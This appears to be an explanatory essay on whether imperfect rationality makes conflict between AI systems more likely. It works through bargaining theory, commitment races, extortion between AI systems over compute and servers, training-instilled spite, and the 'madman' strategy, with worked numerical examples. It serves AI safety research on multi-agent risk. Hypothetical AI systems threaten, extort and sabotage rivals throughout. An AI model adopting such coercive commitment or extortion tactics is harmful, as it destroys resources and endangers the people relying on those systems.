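# Does imperfect rationality make conflict between AI systems more or less likely?

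## What do "imperfectly rational" and "conflict" mean here?

AI safety researchers study conflict between AI systems, meaning cases where two or more systems with different goals fight, sabotage or threaten one another even though a deal would have been better for all of them. Much of the theory comes from economics and the study of war between states, and most of it starts by assuming that agents calculate perfectly. Existing AI systems don't. They misread situations, follow rules they learned under other conditions, and stop looking once an answer seems good enough. These flaws could cause conflicts that better reasoners would avoid, but they could also prevent conflicts that only happen when at least one side calculates well.

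An ideally rational agent has consistent beliefs and preferences and always picks the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the average of how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by how likely the agent thinks that result is. An ideally rational agent can have any goal, including curing diseases or leaving its rivals with nothing. Imperfect rationality is any departure from this ideal.

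In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. The paper applies this definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, defines "conflict" almost identically, as any result in which agents with partly overlapping interests miss a joint gain. By that definition, wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake are all conflicts. Clifton concedes that this breadth is arguably a limitation, since the definition does not single out the really bad cases.

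Fighting destroys things, and both sides know this beforehand. In principle, they could agree to whatever division a war would produce and avoid the destruction. The central puzzle is why capable agents would fight when they would all prefer such a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, criticized the usual accounts of war for skipping this question. He showed that under broad conditions there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, whereas most scholars had assumed that many wars happen because no such settlement exists.

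### Dividing 100 units of compute

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) traces conflicts of interest among agents partly to individual objectives that clash over limited resources. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have to divide 100 units of compute, the processing capacity both need for their work. They can agree on a split or fight. If they fight, each has a 0.5 probability of taking all 100 units, and each loses 15 units regardless of who wins. The expected value of fighting is then 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 units for each system.

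A and B should each accept any share above 35, so B will let A have anything up to 65. Both systems do better with any split that gives A between 35 and 65 than with a fight. These splits form the bargaining range, which is 30 units wide, the same amount that the fight would destroy.

Fearon's general version scales the stake to 1. If A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer a deal to fighting when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In his example, two evenly matched sides dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20, so the range is $30 to $70. Unequal strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win the fight over compute with probability 0.8, the acceptable splits give A between 65 and 95 units, a range still 30 units wide.

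The result depends on three assumptions. First, both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory. Second, neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals, but a side that loves risk may prefer an all-or-nothing fight to a guaranteed half of the prize. Third, the prize must be divisible, like compute and unlike a throne. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots.

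### How ideally rational agents can still fight

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational sides might fail to settle within the bargaining range. One is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A thinks fighting would cost B 15 units with probability 0.8 and only 5 with probability 0.2. As in Fearon's simplest model, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If B's costs are low, it expects 45 from a fight and will concede at most 55. If its costs are high, it will concede up to 65. B will therefore accept a demand for 55 in either case. If A demands 65, it gets 65 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a fight worth 35 to it, for an average of 59. A does better on average by demanding 65, even though this carries a one-in-five chance of war.

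A can't learn B's costs by asking, because B would claim they were low whether or not that was true. Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A side can make its threats more believable by doing something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but such actions also risk war.

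The other reason is an inability to commit in advance to an action that one might later prefer not to take. If the compute example had no uncertainty, but whichever system struck first would win with probability 0.7, each could expect 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 units from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 would give both of them 55. An even split would still leave both better off than war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon explains preventive war similarly. A rising power cannot commit today to making modest demands once it is strong, so its declining rival may fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

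Clifton adds miscoordination, which Fearon's account leaves out. Fearon assumes that rational sides will settle on an efficient equilibrium if one exists. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Clifton assumes only that each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs can be wrong. For example, A and B might each have to make a binding claim to either 60 or 40 units without seeing the other's claim. A 60 and a 40 are compatible, two 40s lead to an even split, and two 60s lead to a fight that leaves each side with an expected 35. Claiming 60 is the better choice for a system that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to claim 40. If both think so, both claim 60 and fight. Commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, can end the same way.

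Clifton argues informally that expected-value maximisers end up in harmful conflict only because of private information, inability to commit or miscoordination, apart from a few implausible edge cases, such as two agents knowingly settling into a bad equilibrium when a better one is available. Systems that could inspect each other's code and sign unbreakable treaties might solve the first two problems. They could still miscoordinate, because agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to.

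*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" more narrowly, only for agents that share an objective and still fail to achieve it. *Institutional AI* (2026) adopts this definition and treats miscoordination as a genuine failure that engineers can fix with shared standards, and conflict as a direct consequence of agents maximising their own utility. This division doesn't fit the compute example well, because two systems that both claim 60 have different objectives and have both maximised, yet they have still failed to coordinate. It also has no obvious place for a fight that starts because one system misjudged its own strength.

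It is better to divide conflicts by how they came about. Calculated conflict follows from choices that were each best by the chooser's own standards, given its information. Error-driven conflict would not have happened if the parties had chosen, predicted and understood as well as their information allowed. Without that limit, every lost bet would count as an error. An observer may find the two hard to tell apart, because a fight that surprises everyone may still have followed from sound calculation on both sides. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads.

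### Ways of falling short of the ideal

Random error is the simplest departure from perfect rationality. A system may rank its options correctly and still sometimes choose the wrong one, such as rejecting an offer of 45 units that it should have accepted. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) lists limits on computation, chance errors in execution and model hallucinations among the causes. It describes such agents with a logit rule, a common form of quantal response, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. In its model, agents try to coordinate with their neighbours in a network, and denser connections reduce the chance of failure but never eliminate it. Many learning programs also deliberately try a random action from time to time to discover something new.

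Biased belief is different because the agent may act flawlessly on false beliefs. If A and B each think they would win with probability 0.7, each expects 55 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both. The range of acceptable splits disappears once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.3, because the excess over 1 then outweighs the combined cost of fighting.

Disagreement about strength does not prove bias, however. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon attributes much of the gap to private information, because Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. By his strict standard, rational agents with the same information must reach the same estimate, so any differences that remain after the sides share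 what they know come from emotion or limits on reasoning. He also suspects that those limits matter more than private information about military strength. Rational leaders who met a stubborn opponent should conclude that the opponent was probably stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning that way in a crisis.

An agent that reasons shallowly has the right facts but stops thinking too early. A may notice that 80 units are better than 60 and demand 80, without working out that B would rather fight than keep 20. The same problem arises when military analysts read the same reports but reach different forecasts because the problem is too complex for them. Fearon calls this bounded rationality, the economists' term for decision-making under limits on reasoning.

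Herbert Simon introduced that idea in the 1950s. *AI Plays?* (2025), following the economist Reinhard Selten, summarises Simon's version as a search for alternatives, satisficing, and the adjustment of aspirations. A satisficer accepts any outcome above a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. The level of the threshold can determine whether two systems reach an agreement. Two systems dividing 100 units that are each content with 40 will both accept any split from 40 to 60. If each insists on 55, they cannot agree, even though a fight is worth only 35 to each of them.

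Finally, an agent may follow a fixed rule, such as halving every disputed resource or answering each attack with an attack. A rule saves computation and may have worked very well where the agent learned it, but it can be wrong elsewhere. It can also clash with another agent's equally sensible rule, as driving on the left clashes with driving on the right.

A trained system can show several of these departures at once, and its designers may not know which. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure the total shortfall instead. They study agents that learn from rewards, and define the loss from an action as the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken. A system that turns down 50 units to fight loses 50 − 35 = 15 by this measure. They attribute the gap between an agent's losses in training and in use to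 differences between the two sets of conditions and to the agent's imperfect generalisation from what it has seen. Their experiments, on two small single-agent tasks with no bargaining, support the prediction that changed conditions do harm.

Qian and colleagues judge actions by their true value, whether or not the agent could have known it. When applied to conflict, this standard mixes bad luck with bad reasoning. In the case where A demands 65 units without knowing B's costs, A's demand is an error by this standard whenever those costs turn out to be low, even though it was the best bet available from A's point of view. This is why the ideal above is defined from the agent's own point of view.

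An error doesn't have to lead to a fight, either. If A accepts 20 units when it would have gotten 35 by fighting, it has made a serious mistake, but B gets the other 80, so nothing is wasted.

### Why spite is not an error

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake, so a spiteful agent can be ideally rational. Better information and unlimited time to think would lead a mistaken agent to change its choice, but would only make a spiteful agent more effective at harming its rival.

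Spite is one of what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting. Others include a taste for risk and unforgivingness, the disposition to punish a counterpart indefinitely rather than accept a second-best settlement. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that an agent that values the other side's loss will mind a fight that destroys resources on both sides less, and will value winning more.

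In the compute example, suppose each system values its own units minus *s* times the other's units. The lowest share that A will accept is then (35 + 65*s*) / (1 + *s*), which is 35 when *s* = 0, as before. At *s* = 0.5 it is 45, and if B is equally spiteful, the range of shares for A that both accept shrinks from 35–65 to 45–55. At *s* = 1 each side will accept no less than 50, and the range closes. Fighting is then no longer a costly conflict by the agents' own standards, because no outcome exists that both prefer to fighting, although it still destroys 30 units of compute.

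Spite belongs in a discussion of imperfect agents, even if it is compatible with perfect rationality, because training can instil it without anyone choosing it. For example, developers may reward a system for maximising its own score minus its opponent's, which is the preference with *s* = 1. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite in nature, where an organism can gain by harming its competitors even if it suffers some harm itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published the report on spite, therefore suggests that developers avoid selecting agents on relative performance, and that they filter the human feedback they train on.

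Errors can also turn into preferences. People in negotiations often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, a bias known as the fixed-pie error. Clifton warns that an AI system that infers human preferences from human behaviour could mistake this bias for spite, and so turn a correctable human mistake into one of its own preferences. Limits on reasoning may also help such preferences survive. Clifton cites a simple bargaining model by Abreu and Sethi (2003) in which a minority of unforgiving agents persists because being more rational carries a penalty. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained agents punish others when doing so also harms themselves.

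### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Fearon argued that nobody can say how much irrationality matters as a cause of war without first spelling out what rational sides would do in the same position. He did not deny that irrationality causes wars. For AI systems, being in the same position means having the same stakes, weapons and information. In the compute example, these are the 100 units, the odds and costs of a fight together with any advantage from striking first, and what each system knows about the other. Preferences must also stay the same, or an effect of spite will look like an effect of error.

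With all of that fixed, departures from ideal rationality can make conflict more or less likely. In the case where A is unsure of B's costs, an ideally rational A demands 65 and runs a one-in-five risk of war. A satisficer content with 50 asks for only that, and B accepts regardless of its costs. In the original case, with no uncertainty, ideally rational systems have a 30-unit range of splits that both would accept. If each system instead overestimates its chance of winning at 0.7, no split is acceptable to both, and they fight.

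Real systems rarely differ only in rationality. A newer model may reason better than an older one and also be better at breaking into a rival's servers. If that skill reduced each side's losses from a fight from 15 units to 5, the bargaining range would shrink to 45–55 with no change in either side's rationality. An older model may keep the peace only because it cannot attack. Holding information fixed means giving a biased agent the same evidence as an ideal one, even though they may draw different conclusions from it. It also matters whether one side or both are imperfectly rational, and whether the other side knows it, because an opponent that knows A will settle for 40 has good reason to offer 40.

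## Which kinds of conflict need calculating agents?

Commitment races and extortion both rely on predicting how the other side will react. A system commits to a demand because it expects the other side to give way, and it makes a threat because it expects the target to comply. A system that can't foresee these reactions has no reason to try either tactic, and others have no reason to try them on a system that doesn't notice commitments or threats. Imperfect rationality could therefore prevent some conflicts, but this argument is only partly right, because a system can end up committed to a demand without having predicted anything.

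### How a commitment race starts

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described how a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its freedom. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher, so a bare refusal isn't convincing. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, with $5,000 at stake, any higher price would cost him over $21,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could have made the same move first, with a firm price of $19,000.

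If every firm offer between a buyer and a seller is absolutely binding and the other side hears it at once, the first offer wins and the sale goes through. Schelling then supposes that they must bargain by letter, and that an offer binds whoever makes it as soon as they sign, before the other side can read it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be committed to incompatible prices, and the sale then falls through although both wanted it.

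Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this reasoning to AI systems that can rewrite their own code. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether they face a bad choice by chance or because somebody arranged it. An ideally rational agent could have other preferences. If, for example, it placed a high value on never rewarding a bully, the argument would not apply to it in the same way.

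The argument has two main premises. One is that consequentialists are bullies, meaning that they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. The other is that they are cowards, meaning that they adapt to the incentives others set, and so give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. If both are true, whoever commits first has a large advantage. *The Commitment Races problem* illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

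Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the others' commitments, regardless of clock time. A consequentialist gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so it can do better by choosing before it learns of them. Schelling had similarly noticed that nobody can deter a bargainer by committing first if the bargainer is known to be out of reach of messages. For an AI system, this creates pressure to commit before thinking much about what other systems might do. All the systems would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each one benefits from committing while it knows less. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the objection that an advanced AI would never make such a stupid commitment, since an earlier and less wise version of the system may have made it.

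Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AGIs each think about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These solutions often agree, but not always. Years later the two systems meet, each judges the other a bully by its own standard, and they go to war. He doesn't claim that such disasters are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

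### The race over 100 units

In the compute example, suppose A and B can each bind themselves to demanding 60 of the 100 units, without seeing whether the other has done so. A system that stays free accepts 40 if the other has bound itself. The payoffs, with A's first, are the same as when the two systems made blind claims for 60 or 40:

| | B binds itself | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **A binds itself** | 35, 35 | 60, 40 |
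| **A stays free** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let *q* be the probability that B binds itself. A then expects 35*q* + 60(1 − *q*) from binding and 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) from staying free. Binding is better when *q* is below 2/3.

There are two equilibria in which only one side binds itself. The binder gets 60, the other gets 40, there is no fight, and neither could do better by changing its own choice. But both systems must expect the same one to be the binder, and two similar systems meeting for the first time may have nothing to base that expectation on. In the symmetric equilibrium, each system binds itself with probability 2/3, which makes the other indifferent between binding and staying free. Both bind themselves, and so end up in conflict, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or about 44% of the time. Each system's expected payoff is about 43.3 units, compared with the 50 each would have had if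 neither had been able to commit. These are cases of calculated conflict, since neither system could have improved on its choice given what it knew.

Larger demands make the race more dangerous. For a demand of *d* units, with *d* between 50 and 65, the threshold for *q* is (*d* − 50)/15. If the only available commitment is to demand 55 units, each system binds itself a third of the time and they collide in about 11% of cases. If it is to demand 64, they collide in about 87% of cases. A system that yields to a demand for 64 keeps only 36, which is barely better than a fight, so it has little reason not to make the same demand.

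Some less capable systems would avoid this. If neither A nor B thinks of binding itself, they split the compute evenly. If only A thinks of it and B takes the best deal on offer, A gets 60 and B gets 40, which is a bad result for B but doesn't involve a fight.

Systems that can't keep their commitments are also safer. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she couldn't have carried it out, and Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine how badly things would have gone if she could have made any threat credible. In the compute example, suppose that attempts to commit work only half the time, and that a system whose attempt fails can still accept 40. Each system is then at most 50% likely to be bound, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so both always try. They collide when both attempts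 succeed, which happens 25% of the time, compared with 44% for fully reliable committers.

Kokotajlo doubts that AI systems will keep this protection. People seldom manage to bind themselves to lifelong revenge, but an AGI could do it by changing its code, and could more easily convince others that it had. It might also care less about its reputation than people do, perhaps because it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that humans do make brutal threats and fight costly fights, especially where no authority keeps order, so it isn't enough for AI systems to be no worse than humans.

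### When extortion pays

Extortion requires both sides to predict what the other will do. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of compute, and A threatens to damage B's servers unless B hands over 10 units. If A carried out the threat, A would lose 5 units and B would lose 20. Once B has refused, A gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a calculating B will ignore it unless A has bound itself to follow through.

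Assume that A can do that. If B pays with probability *y*, the threat is worth 10*y* − 5(1 − *y*) to A, which is positive only when *y* is above one-third. B is therefore safe from a calculating A if B can't register threats, or if it registers them and reliably refuses to pay. Schelling observed that a threat of mutual destruction is useless against an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. This was part of his wider argument that intelligence and strength can be handicaps in bargaining, which also bears on whether seeming irrational is an advantage.

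A target that always pays suffers extortion but not destructive conflict. B loses 10 units to A each time, and no servers are damaged. The most damage occurs when B pays just often enough to make threats worthwhile for A. If B pays 40% of the time, A expects to gain 1 unit by making the threat, so it does. B then refuses in 60% of cases, and each refusal destroys 25 units, so the average loss is 15 units per threat. If B paid 90% of the time, the average loss would be only 2.5. If B paid 30% of the time, A would expect to lose by threatening and would leave B alone.

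Random mistakes can also attract threats. Suppose B intends never to pay but pays by mistake one time in ten. At the costs above, this is too rare to tempt A. A threat that demands *D* units and costs *c* to carry out is profitable on average when the target yields with a probability above *c*/(*D* + *c*). If A could damage B's servers for only 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 1/11, or about 9%, and B's occasional mistakes would attract threats, nine in ten of which would end in damage. Kokotajlo suggests that some AGI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than humans are, which would also lower the cost of carrying out a threat.

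An agent that can't register threats also can't be deterred. Suppose A could seize 10 of B's units, and B has bound itself to respond to any seizure with an attack that would leave A 20 units worse off. If A can weigh the consequences, it leaves the units alone. If A can't register the warning, it seizes them and B attacks. The same inability that protects a system from extortion can therefore lead it to start fights that a better reasoner would have avoided.

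### Commitments that nobody calculated

Calculation also restrains systems in the race. An ideally rational A stays free if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to bind itself, and it becomes more cautious as the losses from fighting grow. If each side lost 25 units in a fight instead of 15, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 2/5, and the systems would collide in 16% of cases instead of 44%. A system that doesn't foresee the collision has no reason to be more careful when the losses grow.

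A system that reasons only one step ahead notices that 60 is more than 50, assumes that the other side will give way, and binds itself. Two such systems collide every time. This is error-driven conflict, because each would have stayed free if it had correctly predicted the other. A system that thinks one step further expects its opponent to bind itself and therefore stays free, so two of these systems split the compute evenly. With yet another step, each system expects the other to stay free, so both bind themselves and collide again. In this game, neither more reasoning nor less steadily reduces the risk of conflict.

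In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers a more hopeful version of this point, the objection that an AGI foolish enough to rush into commitments would also fall for many other silly arguments about acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He answers that people should hope so but not count on it. The objection assumes that an AGI with poor judgment about commitments would be incompetent in general, but a system could be good at defending servers, or at breaking into them, and still be naive about bargaining.

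A system may also be committed without having chosen to be. Schelling noted that negotiators often work under instructions they can't change, like a messenger who has travelled too far to receive new orders. If the other side can see this, the instructions work as a commitment. A company might tell its AI negotiator never to accept less than 60 units because that seemed like a sensible target. If the other system's owner does the same, the two systems will fight every time they meet, even though neither company had a commitment race in mind. Schelling warned that an observer can rarely tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

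Moderate rules can cause fights too. Suppose training has rewarded B for equal splits, so that B always insists on 50 units and ignores other agents' commitments. If A knows this, it settles for 50. If A is unsure, it may try committing to a demand of 60, which gives it 60 units if B yields and 35 if B is stubborn. Not committing gives A 50 in either case, so A does better by committing as long as it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that B is stubborn. If A commits and B turns out to be stubborn, they fight, even though B's demand was reasonable. Ignoring commitments therefore deters other agents from making them only if those agents know about it.

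The rate of conflict also depends on how common simple systems are. Suppose many systems meet at random. Some never bind themselves and always accept the best deal on offer, and the rest are calculating. The calculating systems know the proportions but can't tell which type they are facing. If a fifth of the population never binds itself, the calculating systems bind themselves with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3. The overall rate of binding therefore stays at 2/3, and 4/9 of meetings still end in a fight. Simple systems reduce the rate of fighting only once they exceed a third of the population, because the calculating systems are then binding themselves every time and can't compensate any further. If half the population never binds itself, a quarter of meetings end in a fight.

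Calculating systems also offset unthinking systems that always demand 60. They bind themselves less often as the unthinking systems become more common, so the number of fights doesn't rise as long as the unthinking systems make up less than two-thirds of the population. Above two-thirds, no calculating system binds itself, so adding more unthinking systems does increase the number of fights.

### Can a decision procedure avoid the race?

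Better reasoning might eventually remove the commitment race if a simple and safe procedure existed for doing so. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed one, in which a system resists another's influence by not simulating it until after committing (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might help in a narrower case, where both sides have raced and their demands overlap slightly, by keeping that overlap from leading to disaster. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any party worse off, have a similar aim. The author had also become less certain that the proposal would work, because it relied on both sides thinking clearly about what to commit to, which imperfectly rational systems may not do.

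Another candidate is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose B considers 50 units fair and A demands 60. If B accepts with probability *a* and otherwise fights, A expects 60*a* + 35(1 − *a*), which is less than 50 when *a* is below 0.6. So if B accepts slightly less than 60% of the time, A can't gain by demanding 60 instead of 50, no matter how early it commits. If A demands 60 anyway, B expects about 38 units, only 2 fewer than if it always gave in.

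Once A has bound itself, B does better by accepting, so B's refusals depart from ideal rationality unless B values standing firm for its own sake. B's rule prevents a fight that case-by-case calculation would risk, but only if A knows about the rule and responds to it. If A has already committed to 60, or sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share, the rule leads to a fight about 40% of the time.

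In later comments on his post, Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such situations well. But he worried that the systems people build might be consequentialists in his narrow sense. Developers might design them that way because standard accounts of rationality recommend it, or a system might become that way early in its development and get caught in a race before it learned better.

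Kokotajlo also suspected, though he hoped to be wrong, that no simple decision procedure solves the problem. The usual candidates are formal decision theories, which specify how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. He thought that perhaps neither these nor any similar simple algorithm would do well among many different agents that interact for a long time, learn about each other and modify themselves, and that even most ordinary people might do better there than the best such algorithm.

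As alternatives, Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a constraint against being exploited, having it postpone detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to, and drawing on the norms of fairness that human cultures have developed. One objection to the first is that would-be exploiters can reason the same way. They may fear that compromising would lose them bargaining power, and so adopt their own constraint against compromise. He accepted that an agent that never gives in to threats can still suffer badly if others have already committed to carrying out their threats, even when they gain nothing by it.

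Kokotajlo was nevertheless fairly optimistic. Realistic agents, whether biological or artificial, don't start out as pure consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, and evolution or training will often have given them some defences against exploitation. Bullying works well among agents that always give in, but where many agents resist, it wastes resources, leads to fights and may provoke the others into joining forces against the bully. He expected societies of AGIs to handle these problems better than humans do, though he still ranked commitment races among his highest priorities.

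## Does it pay to be, or to seem, irrational?

An agent that nobody can reason with has an advantage in a dispute, because others can avoid a fight only by giving it what it wants. Schelling's examples were a fanatical anarchist and patients in mental hospitals, who could get their way by threatening suicide because people believed them. This idea became known as the "rationality of irrationality".

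In the compute example, if B would insist on 60 of the 100 units whatever A did, it would get them without a fight, just as if it had committed first. If B insisted on 70, A would rather fight than keep only 30. Stubbornness helps an agent only if its demand is within the bargaining range and the other side knows the agent won't back down.

B could also get its 60 units by pretending to be stubborn. According to LSE's *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, seeming mad may help a leader, but real madness is likely to cause strategic errors. Ideally, an agent would reason well while seeming irrational.

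### The political uses of madness

The nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave the fullest early account of this idea in two lectures in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the printed version of the first lecture, treats a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or accepts. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible even though carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit (like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer), leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. He added that Hitler did the last of these by actually being irrational.

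In the second lecture, Ellsberg distinguished two kinds of apparent madness (McManus 2019, *Revisiting the Madman Theory*). One is unpredictability, where the victim thinks the blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything. The other is consistent behaviour based on unusual payoffs, such as complete indifference to the costs of war.

The first kind needs very high stakes to work. In the earlier threat, A demands 10 of B's units and threatens 20 units of damage to B's servers. If the chance of attack is 1%, B's expected loss from refusing is only 0.2 units, so B should refuse. B should give in only if an attack would do more than 1,000 units of damage, a hundred times the demand. Nuclear war could easily meet that condition, but most disputes over servers would not. The second kind works at lower stakes. If B knows that A values revenge more than the 5 units A would lose by attacking, B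 expects to lose 20 units for certain if it refuses, so it hands over the 10.

Richard Nixon later coined the name "Madman Theory" for his hope that North Vietnam would make peace if it believed he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg didn't think Nixon had got the idea from him. He told McManus that he had meant the idea as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not as advice. Schelling was also more cautious than his examples suggest. According to a letter in Inference that cites the historian Austin Long, Schelling thought pretending to be crazy was unpromising and recommended ambiguity, in which threats are vague and a crisis might slip out of anyone's control.

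### When a reputation for madness helps

McManus argues that a threat needs an assurance to go with it. The target has to believe that it will suffer if it refuses, and also that it will be left alone if it complies. She therefore sorts reputations for madness by two questions. Does the leader seem to calculate on the basis of extreme preferences, or to act on something other than consequences, such as anger? And does the madness apply only to certain issues or provocations, or to everything? Her predictions, with the case she studied for each, are:

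| | Extreme preferences | Not weighing consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited to some situations** | Helpful (Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis) |
| **Applies everywhere** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Qaddafi against Reagan) |

The server example shows why the assurance matters. Suppose B thinks A is 60% likely to attack if B refuses. If A never attacks after being paid, paying 10 units saves B an expected loss of 12, so B pays. If A is so erratic that it attacks 30% of the time even after being paid, paying saves B an expected loss of only 6, so B refuses, even though the threat is just as credible.

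Opponents of a leader with extreme preferences about everything expect each concession to bring another demand, so they may prefer to fight before the leader grows stronger. This is another case of Fearon's commitment problem. Kydd and McManus found in a formal model that, for this reason, peaceful coercion can be harder when war is less damaging.

In September 1938 Britain and France let Hitler annex the Sudetenland, the part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had called Hitler "half mad" that month, but told his cabinet after meeting him that he had seen "no signs of insanity". McManus concludes that British officials expected Hitler to weigh the consequences of his actions, but thought he cared to an extreme degree about uniting Germans. They gave way because they believed, or at least hoped, that he had no extreme demands beyond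 that. Her four cases make the theory plausible but don't test it, because other factors, including how determined the opponents were, also affected the outcomes.

In this account, the most useful kind of "madness" is having extreme preferences, such as spite, which are compatible with ideal rationality. A leader who acts on impulse gains less, because some opponents who would yield if resisting meant certain war will resist if war is only possible.

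### The statistical record

McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, tested the theory on a much larger set of leaders, using news reports to measure how mad others thought each leader was. She examined how often states started militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force) with these leaders, using 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. She also examined how often the targets responded when these leaders started disputes, using 759 disputes.

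McManus found that a reputation for madness did not deter other states from starting disputes. Compared with leaders who had no such reputation, those with a strong one were more likely to be targeted, and those with a slight one were about 1.4 times as likely. The result for strong reputations held when she used only non-American news sources and when she left out English-speaking Western countries. Journalists may call a leader mad because of conflicts already under way, but she measured reputation a year before the disputes and controlled for each leader's recent disputes.

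When leaders with a strong reputation for madness started a dispute, the target was more likely to respond. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall, but it made a response less likely when the leader's state held less than about 40% of the two states' combined military capabilities. McManus reported this condition in a correction, after finding a coding error in her measure of relative strength. She suggests that strength matters because a strong state under a leader who seems mad can't convincingly promise to stop once it gets its way. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because relative strength did not have the same effect on whether other states started disputes.

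The finding about responses to strong reputations is also less certain than the one about deterrence. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. In her main analysis, leaders with strong reputations were themselves less likely than others to respond to a challenge, which suggests that many were less reckless than people thought.

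Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, found somewhat more support for the strategy of seeming mad. In five survey experiments, seeming mad gave leaders limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significantly reduced their support at home, which could cancel out the gains. Seeming mad on purpose is also hard. McManus cites Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

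### When both sides can pretend

So far only one side has had a reputation for irrationality. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies what happens when either bargainer might be an obstinate type, which always demands the same share, accepts anything at least that good and rejects everything else. Both sides know how common such types are, but neither can tell whether it is facing one. Levin's lecture notes on the paper, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), give a simplified version that fits the compute example if A and B wait instead of fighting. Neither can use the 100 units until they agree, and each day of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 1%.

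Suppose 5% of systems are obstinate and demand 60 units of compute. The rest are ideally rational, and two of them would split the compute evenly if each knew the other was rational too.

If a rational B offers an even split, it reveals that it isn't obstinate, since an obstinate system would never make that offer. If A keeps demanding 60, it might still be obstinate. A can then wait for B to give in, and B, expecting this, does best to accept 40 at once. A would be in the same position if it offered an even split while B demanded 60, so both start by demanding 60, whether or not they are obstinate.

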